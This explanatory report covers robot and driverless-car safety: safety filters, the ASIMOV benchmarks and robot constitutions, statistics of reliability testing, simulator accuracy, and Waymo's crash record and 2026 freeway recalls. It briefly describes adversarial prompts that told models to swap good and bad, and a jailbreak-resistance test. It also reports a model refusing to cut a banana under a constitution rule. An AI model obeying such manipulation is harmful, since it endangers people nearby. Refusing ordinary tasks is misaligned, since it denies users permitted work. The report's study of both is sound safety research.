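$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{AI}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

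If the AI's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Take a wheeled robot that moves straight toward a person who is standing still. It must stay at least $d_{\min}$ away, so $h = d - d_{\min}$, where $d$ is the current distance. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, which turns the condition into

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min}).$$

With $\alpha$ at 2 per second and a minimum distance of half a meter, the robot may travel at up to 3 meters per second when it is 2 meters from the person. If the AI commands 1 meter per second, the filter leaves the speed unchanged until the robot is 1 meter from the person. It then cuts the speed to 0.6 meters per second at 0.8 meters, 0.2 meters per second at 0.6 meters, and zero at half a meter.

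The result depends on matching $\alpha$ to the brakes. At 10 per second, the filter would let the robot travel at full speed until it was 10 centimeters from the half-meter line. The robot in the earlier example needs 15 centimeters to stop, so it would cross the line. The result also depends on the person's movement. If the person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, the filter requires the robot to back away at 0.6 meters per second when they are 1 meter apart. A robot with a wall behind it cannot meet this condition, which is one reason to combine such a filter with a larger protective distance.

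The filter also relies on the measured distance, so an error in that measurement changes where the robot stops, even when the filter solves its equation correctly. If the sensor reads $d + e$ when the true distance is $d$, the robot may travel at $\alpha(d + e - d_{\min})$ and comes to rest at $d_{\min} - e$. A reading that is 30 centimeters too long leaves the person 20 centimeters of space instead of 50, and one that is 50 centimeters too long leaves none.

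Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every distance reading, though this keeps the robot farther away than necessary. This works for a laser scanner with a known error, but not for a vision model that misses a person entirely, because the filter then has no distance to work from. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about planning software, which cannot enforce a rule about a hazard that the robot's perception missed or attached to the wrong object. Certified scanners have gaps too, since one that sweeps a flat plane near the floor detects a person's legs but not a hand reaching across a table.

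### Gentle movements with dangerous results

A robot could place a soft toy on a hot stove slowly, with little force and with nobody nearby. It would pass every check described so far and might start a fire. Engineers could forbid the robot to put anything on the stove, but then it couldn't put a pan there. The right rule depends on recognizing the toy and the hot stove, and on knowing that the toy could catch fire.

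The toy is an example from Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use "semantic safety" for the many common-sense rules a robot should follow, such as not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. To test models on these rules, they built the ASIMOV benchmark at Google DeepMind. They started with images of ordinary tasks in homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. For each image, they used a model to suggest a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator to make that change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. Another part of the benchmark consists of short written scenarios based on injury reports from US hospital emergency departments.

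The model under test labels each instruction as undesirable or not, and its score is the percentage of labels that match those of human judges. Random guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's model at the time, scored 83.6%.

Sermanet and colleagues then tried to raise the score with a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain language placed at the start of the model's instructions. People wrote some of the constitutions, including the Three Laws of Robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. A model generated others from the dangerous scenes, with rules such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A model then searched for situations where a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to fit. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version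 requires it to minimize harm.

They compared 339 constitutions, each in an ordinary test and an adversarial one. In the adversarial test, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
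| Two lines on what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is 26 points above the score without a constitution, but most of the gain comes from the adversarial test. The gain in the ordinary test is only 4 points, and there the two-line constitution did slightly better than the one with 128 rules. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favors constitutions because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. Long constitutions seem to help mainly when the model's own judgement has gone wrong. The longest in the table is about the length of a short novel, so processing it slows the robot down.

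Rules can also make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because of a rule in its constitution about protecting fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues propose running the constitution on a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before the robot carries it out. They did not build one, but they did have a second model check seven dangerous driving commands, and several versions caught all seven. One of those versions had no constitution, only a prompt with an instruction to reason first and a reminder that the situation was real. With only seven commands, a single miss changes the score by 14 percentage points.

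### From knowing the rule to applying it

A model may correctly identify a hot cup as dangerous for a child but fail to detect the child in time. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images with a physical rule attached. On text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, among the largest models of late 2025, picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top score was only 74% when models had to judge whether a given action would make an injury more or less likely.

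GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognizing risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when a robot might have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, which could make the robot act too late to prevent a fall or a scald.

The images tested whether models respect a particular robot's physical limits. A prompt might state that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and ask the model to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers included a forbidden object. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors.

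Small, fast models, the ones most likely to run on board a robot, generally scored lower. More time to reason helped them, but it makes the robot wait. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on just 200 examples, teaching it to list each object and check it against the rule before answering. It then broke the rules less often than any other model they compared, and its reasoning was half as long. Because they made the training examples with the same method as the test, the gain may be smaller in a real kitchen. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) takes these results to mean that models don't learn physical safety from size alone. That fits the effect of the training, although the larger models did better.

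Google DeepMind added two further tests in 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced one of them, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July. It tests whether a planning model that directs a separate vision-language-action model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. Google DeepMind calls the planner it released that month its safest robotics model so far, based on the company's own tests of how well the model follows safety rules and detects nearby people.

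Robots also inherit their underlying models' weakness to manipulation. The second test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures how well a model resists it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google released the test in November and said its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of attempts. That is far better than the adversarial scores of 2025, though the tests differ, and one attempt in 200 still succeeds.

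To be safe, a robot has to do more than refuse bad instructions. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many household dangers arise during harmless tasks. A robot asked to fry an egg, for example, has to turn off the stove afterward. A filter that aborts the task when it detects heat could leave the pan on the burner.

Robot tests can miss such problems if they check only the end result. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticizes existing tests for reducing safety to a few collision checks or the robot's final position, and offers 66 scenarios that also vary the instruction and the camera images. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) uses existing robot tests but checks the recorded movements for safety violations. A robot that delivers a cup after knocking over a glass counts as an unsafe success.

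### Critics and the industry's reply

The complaint that physical filters are mature while the AI's judgement is barely guarded also applies to standards and tests. Ando writes that existing standards do not by themselves cover dangerous meanings, ambiguous instructions or who may order a robot to do what. *ARC* (2026) calls the ASIMOV-Agentic test necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behavior but does not certify the whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For instance, a factory may want its robots to stop whenever people come near, while a hospital needs them to work beside patients.

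The critics are right to doubt the AI's judgement. A typical score of 88% on the first ASIMOV benchmark means about one wrong answer in eight, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. But some of their evidence is old. *ARC* still relies on the rule-breaking rates from 2025, and newer models do better on Google DeepMind's tests.

Nvidia's Halos for Robotics is a package of hardware, software and inspection services for robot safety. It launched in June 2026 with Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses and factories, as its first user, according to Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*. Nvidia says the main processor runs the AI while a physically isolated safety processor, with its own power supply and clock, can stop or slow the robot. Other software checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar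 conditions such as dimmed lights. When it detects one of these, the system stops relying on the AI's view of the scene and returns to the robot's ordinary protection.

This addresses one of the critics' concerns, since a fault in the main processor need not disable the safety system. It does much less to prevent errors of judgement. Halos detects people, vehicles and equipment faults, but none of the functions Nvidia describes would determine that a soft toy doesn't belong on a stove. Google DeepMind's planning models come closer to making such judgements, but they are the kind of large model that the simpler layer is meant to check.

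One use of Halos gives the AI more control over the safety system. Automated forklifts often crawl or stop inside truck trailers because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. In Nvidia's design, cameras around the loading area feed a vision model that tracks people and vehicles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the model detects no workers in the area, the safety processor switches off the forklift's onboard protection, then switches it back on when a worker steps in or a camera view degrades. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

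Nvidia's claim that this removes the tension between safety and productivity goes too far. In the usual layered design, a simple system catches the AI's mistakes, but here a mistake by the AI can turn the simple system off. The camera-monitoring software can detect steam on a lens, but it may not flag a clear image in which the vision model has missed a worker crouching behind a pallet. While the forklift's own protection is off, that worker's safety depends on how often the model misses people, which only testing can show.

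## How much testing shows that a machine is safe

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. A robot that makes 300 test movements without a mistake may still get one movement in a hundred wrong, the same rate as the robot in the earlier example that makes 100 mistakes a day. The test rules out a very bad robot, such as one that fails one time in ten, but it can't distinguish an excellent robot from a mediocre one.

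### The rule of three

Suppose the robot fails each trial with probability $p$, and no trial affects another. It passes one trial with probability $1-p$ and $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, statisticians look for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

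$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if a machine completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that.

Robot researchers typically compare policies (the trained models that choose a robot's movements) on only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Even if all 30 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show that a robot with 10,000 movements a day makes at most one mistake a day, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a mistake. To show at most one a year, the tester needs about 11 million, or three years of operation. In general, a machine has to run without failing for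 three times as long as the time between failures that its maker wants to claim.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

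Showing an improvement takes far more driving, because the tester has to count deaths and tell a real difference from chance. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human death rate per mile and $A$ the fraction by which the cars are truly safer. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence, the number of miles is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,(1-A)}{A^2\,\lambda_0}.$$

If the cars are 20% safer, this comes to about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the cars in about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 either way by chance, so a gap of 25 usually stands out. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts would be 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. Because the formula divides by $A^2$, a smaller improvement takes many more miles to show. For cars that are 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at 215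 billion miles.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than the human rate, with none during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

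The software engineer Derek Jones calls the resulting centuries of driving "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He points out that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that a larger fleet would need fewer years. Waymo's fleet of almost 4,000 robotaxis is already about 40 times the size that Kalra and Paddock assumed, so its crash statistics build up much faster. But a larger fleet must still drive the same number of miles, and it drives them among the public. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die in the first 275 million miles.

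The death rate for human drivers also changes during a long test. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because carmakers built safer vehicles. A driverless car that matched human drivers at the start of such a period could therefore have a higher death rate than they do by the end.

### When old evidence stops counting

These calculations assume that trials are independent, conditions stay the same and nobody changes the machine. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculations useful, because a safety claim that lacks support even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

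Suppose the 300 clean trials consist of ten attempts in each of 30 kitchens, and a robot that fails in a given kitchen always fails there. The nine repeats in each kitchen add no information, so the tester effectively has 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%. Failures on the road can also cluster, for example along one stretch of wet highway. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when a car's failures come in consecutive miles, it needs more driving to regain the same confidence than when they are isolated.

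Evidence of safety counts for less in new conditions, even when they look easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In the example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for only as much as about 120 in summer. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't settle the remaining doubt about whether summer is as safe. The figure of 120 depends on the numbers chosen for the example, but old evidence would count for even less after a move to harder conditions. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, gives the example of a mobile robot that its developers have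 validated for a mapped warehouse aisle but not for a loading dock, where obstacles behave less predictably.

Software updates are the biggest obstacle to showing safety through testing because, under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so each version drives 6 million miles. If no one is injured, that is enough to compare the version's injury rate with that of human drivers, but it is only about 2% of the distance needed to compare death rates.

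Redesigning a car after a death may also make the company's earlier data obsolete, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out. The company should still fix the fault, but it then knows less about the new version than it knew about the old one.

The strict rule is probably too strict for small changes. If engineers correct a street name on the map, the brakes' test record still applies. But if they retrain a neural network, they can't easily establish which of its behaviors stayed the same.

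### Testing in simulation

A simulator can run a million trials without breaking a glass. Those trials support a claim about the real robot only if the simulated robot fails wherever the real one would, and the sim-to-real gap often starts with contact and friction. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingers, a robot has to squeeze with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram glass with a coefficient of 0.5 needs 4.9 newtons. If water halves the friction, it needs 9.8. A robot that squeezes with 7 newtons would hold the dry glass in every one of a million simulated trials and drop the wet one every time.

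Developers often have to guess such values. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test for robots, estimates many objects' masses from their volumes. It assigns friction from a coarse class of material, which its software infers partly from how the object looks. Simulated cameras also produce cleaner images than real ones, without the stray reflections and odd lighting that can cause errors in a vision model.

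People are even harder to simulate. If a car brakes for a cyclist and there is no collision, a tester can judge whether the braking was necessary only by reconstructing what would have happened without it, including how the cyclist would have reacted. The answer therefore depends on the model of the cyclist. Salako and Muhammad (2026) make this point about such reconstructions in general in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

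To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then correlate the success rates. A correlation of 1 means that the real rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. For three existing simulators, the average correlations were only 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. Unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble on the real robot, but one simulator didn't test for them, and in another, changes in the layout of objects caused more trouble. After the policies had a little extra training in the best simulator, its correlation rose to 0.875.

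Newer simulators often match real results more closely. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, turned short videos of real rooms into simulated ones. Simulated and real scores had an average correlation of 0.9 across six scenes, with 20 real runs per policy. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 against 752 real attempts to pick up objects, with less certain results for opening and closing things. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulator is a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with real ones. Jain and colleagues had found that openly available models of this kind struggled with physical contact, so the approach seems to have improved quickly.

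Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far from them. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real attempts and 34% of simulated ones. The correlation across three policies was still 0.88, because the weakest policy came last in both settings. *DREAM* (2026) also reports simulated results that were too low, while Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, found simulated results that were too high.

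| Study | Comparison | Correlation | Simulated success against real |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimFoundry* | Three policies stacking dishes | 0.88 | 36 to 66 percentage points lower |
| *X2Real* | General tasks; then precise tasks as well | 0.96; 0.74 | 70 points lower on one task |
| *DREAM* | Three kinds of policy on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | Mostly 7 to 14 points lower |
| Hickok | Five policies on 45 matched layouts, 225 real runs | 0.90 | 9 to 31 points higher |

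Hickok's five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality. But one of them put a single object into a bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts and three out of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. Simulated success rates were too high in some cases and too low in others, and the errors differed between policies, so a developer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

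These studies show that a good simulator can help a developer choose the better of two policies. They provide little evidence about rare failures, since even a perfect score on 45 real layouts would leave an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* offers a partial remedy by combining a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. It uses the real trials to estimate how far the simulated ones can be trusted, so its statistical bounds stay valid even when the simulator is wrong.

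### Hard cases and minor incidents

Most miles are uneventful, so car developers also test chosen scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. To turn the results into a failure rate per mile, they need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. If a car fails in one of every 100 such encounters and meets one every 100,000 miles, it fails once every 10 million miles. If such encounters are actually ten times as common as estimated, the same test result means one failure every million miles.

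*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody has a sound rule for when to stop such tests or a way to calculate the risk that remains. It cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search for hard cases might find many such faults but miss a few that cause a failure every five years, and fixing only the rare ones would barely improve safety. In a fleet of 5,000 machines in constant use, however, a 5,000-year fault would cause a failure about once a year.

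Minor incidents provide evidence sooner than deaths do. As the table of miles shows, comparing crashes with the human rate can take as little as 1.6 million miles. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is stable. Human drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death in 2013, but driverless cars could have a different ratio. A driverless car that never scraped parked cars but sometimes failed to see pedestrians at night could crash less often than human drivers and still cause more deaths.

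The number of disengagements, or times a human safety driver takes over, is an even less reliable sign of safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn that treating a fall in this number as proof of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, because it rewards companies for reducing takeovers instead of accidents. Safety drivers may also come to trust an improving car, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should.

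Poor records make it even harder to judge safety from testing. A system that decides when a car should brake can raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. If the log records only that the system failed, an assessor can't tell which mistake it made. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they try to be cautious.

### Staged release and safety cases

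Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot projects as a step between testing and general release. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited use and makes a safety claim only for the next period of operation. Each period without a failure supports a somewhat larger claim, so the risk is small while there is little evidence.

The company still has to expand slowly. If ten robots work for a month without a failure, the rule of three means that the fleet could still average as many as three failures a month. At the same rate per robot, a fleet of 100 could average as many as 30. A small fleet also can't reveal problems that occur only with many machines, such as the mass stoppage in Wuhan.

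A safety case combines these kinds of evidence, and it can reduce the testing needed by relying on how engineers built the machine. For the robot with the cup, engineers could show by inspection and calculation that the speed limiter works whatever the AI commands. Tests would then only need to support the remaining claims, such as that the robot rarely spills hot tea on anyone.

The calculation by Zhao, Robu and colleagues shows how much such knowledge is worth. Suppose that before any road test an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that engineers have verified. Being cautious, the assessor assumes that if this is wrong, the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, which is the hardest case to detect. Every clean mile then raises the odds that the car is safe:

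$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(p-\epsilon)n}.$$

Here $p$ is the human death rate per mile, $\epsilon$ is the rate for a car 100 times safer, and $n$ is the number of miles driven without a death. Going from 90% to 95% confidence raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. This roughly doubles them, so it takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles to reach 95%.

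The weakness is the 90% figure, which rests on expert judgement. An overconfident expert will approve a car after too little driving. Strigini, writing about this work, concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people had before it. A safety case can also be incomplete if it covers only broken parts. A camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognize a person in a costume, so the standard ISO 21448 covers systems that perform badly without any fault, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults in cars. An update can also make the whole argument out of date, even after a regulator has accepted the argument.

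### Benchmark scores and deployment

Ando argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that success on a benchmark is not evidence that a robot is ready for use. A benchmark measures whether a robot can do a task under stated conditions. Buyers also need to know how long the robot takes to set up, how often people have to help it, and whether it still works after an update or at another site. A hospital robot may navigate a corridor well but deliver nothing because the elevators are always full. Another robot may have few collisions only because an engineer keeps restarting it.

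Ando would treat safety, security and control over updates as separate requirements, so that skill at the task could not make up for failing one of them. Researchers would publish a short card with each robot, listing the number of trials, human interventions, slowest response times and conditions the robot can't handle. Where they had no data, they could write "not measured", which would at least stop readers from assuming too much.

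This proposal has no data of its own, but Hickok reports evidence that supports it. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, policies that score above 90% fall below 30%, in some cases to zero, after modest changes to the test. In Hickok's own benchmark, the best system on the real arm combined a large language model with a robot policy. A typical attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for the robot policy alone. The benchmark's time limit didn't count the periods when the arm stood still while the language model was processing, though users would notice these delays.

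Ando suggests checking whether robots that do well on the proposed measures at the start of a pilot need less human help later. He doesn't claim to have proved that the measures predict success in the field. Because this check, like much of the evidence on the card, requires robots in use, it can't replace a cautious first release.

### Cheaper tests for software

The rule of three applies to software too, but software developers can usually run more trials. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs 3 million runs without a failure. If a program takes a hundredth of a second per run, one computer finishes in about eight hours and can repeat the test after every update. A robot that takes ten seconds per grasp needs 347 days of continuous work. Someone has to reset the objects and replace worn parts during that time, and the developers will probably change the software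 before the test ends.

Running many software tests helps only if they resemble real use. A program may process 3 million ordinary names correctly and crash on the first one with an apostrophe, just as a robot may fail on its first wet glass. Realistic testing also takes too long when software has to be extremely reliable. Strigini and Bev Littlewood made this argument in 1993, using the example of a commercial aircraft with at most one accident per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with flight records alone would take 3 billion accident-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft in constant flight.

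## Driverless vehicles: the record on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis have covered enough miles for some safety comparisons with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. But in 2026 its cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, and California banned them from its freeways. A car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still fail in situations that most people handle easily.

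### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with injuries over this distance, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024. The figure of 183 comes from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo counts any crash that involved contact with its car and injured someone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

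The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where the company's cars operate, and they leave out freeways. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own count is per car, so counting human drivers' crashes instead of their vehicles would make them look almost twice as safe as they are.

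Waymo then adjusts the human figure for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo counts every 68 recorded crashes as 100. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a city's center and twice in its suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is four. If a taxi fleet does 90% of its driving in the center, its crash rate should be compared with 5.6 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2). Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the traffic data are yearly averages, even though people crash more often late at night.

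| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Crash that opens an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
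| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The difference is too large to be luck, even with only three serious crashes to go on. The 95% upper limit on a count of three is about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than the estimate for human drivers. The count could rise a little, because Waymo doesn't include a crash in this category until it has the police report. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, which are too rare to compare over this distance.

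About half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

### What outside researchers found

Waymo wrote this comparison itself, so outside checks are important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund, published one in July. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

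By Teoh and colleagues' count, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's own analysis found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82%, from very different underlying rates. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's figures are 0.67 and 3.77. Because the two methods produced similar ratios from such different rates, it is less likely that the result comes from a choice in either method.

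The IIHS results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The injury result comes from 14 crashes, and nobody recorded whether another seven caused injuries. If all seven had, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72% lower than the human rate.

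The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Waymo's newer vehicles could explain part of the difference, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers in recent models. Liability claims reflect fault more closely than crash counts do. The study isn't fully independent, however, because Waymo took part in it.

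Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags open even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

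The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with that average is right for a city that wants to know whether its streets have become safer, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also pools results from all its software versions, so a recent update could make the cars drive worse without changing Waymo's average much.

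The results also apply only where the cars have driven, which analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note is on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing crashes by miles doesn't make a comparison valid if the roads and conditions differ. Waymo leaves freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026, out of its results because it has too few freeway miles.

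### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo launched freeway rides in November 2025, according to Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. Five more such events occurred on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to planned closures, the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

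On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The next day, Waymo stopped freeway rides across its fleet.

On June 8 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said the software sometimes failed to recognize construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and that both could happen at once. For example, a car might treat a closed lane as a clear way around a slow truck.

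Waymo began sending out corrected software on June 16, and all its driverless cars had it by June 29. The new version recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway rides on June 25.

After the correction, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 the company updated the software again to keep cars away from such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on another freeway briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same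 Day* (Rivers, 2026).

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them.

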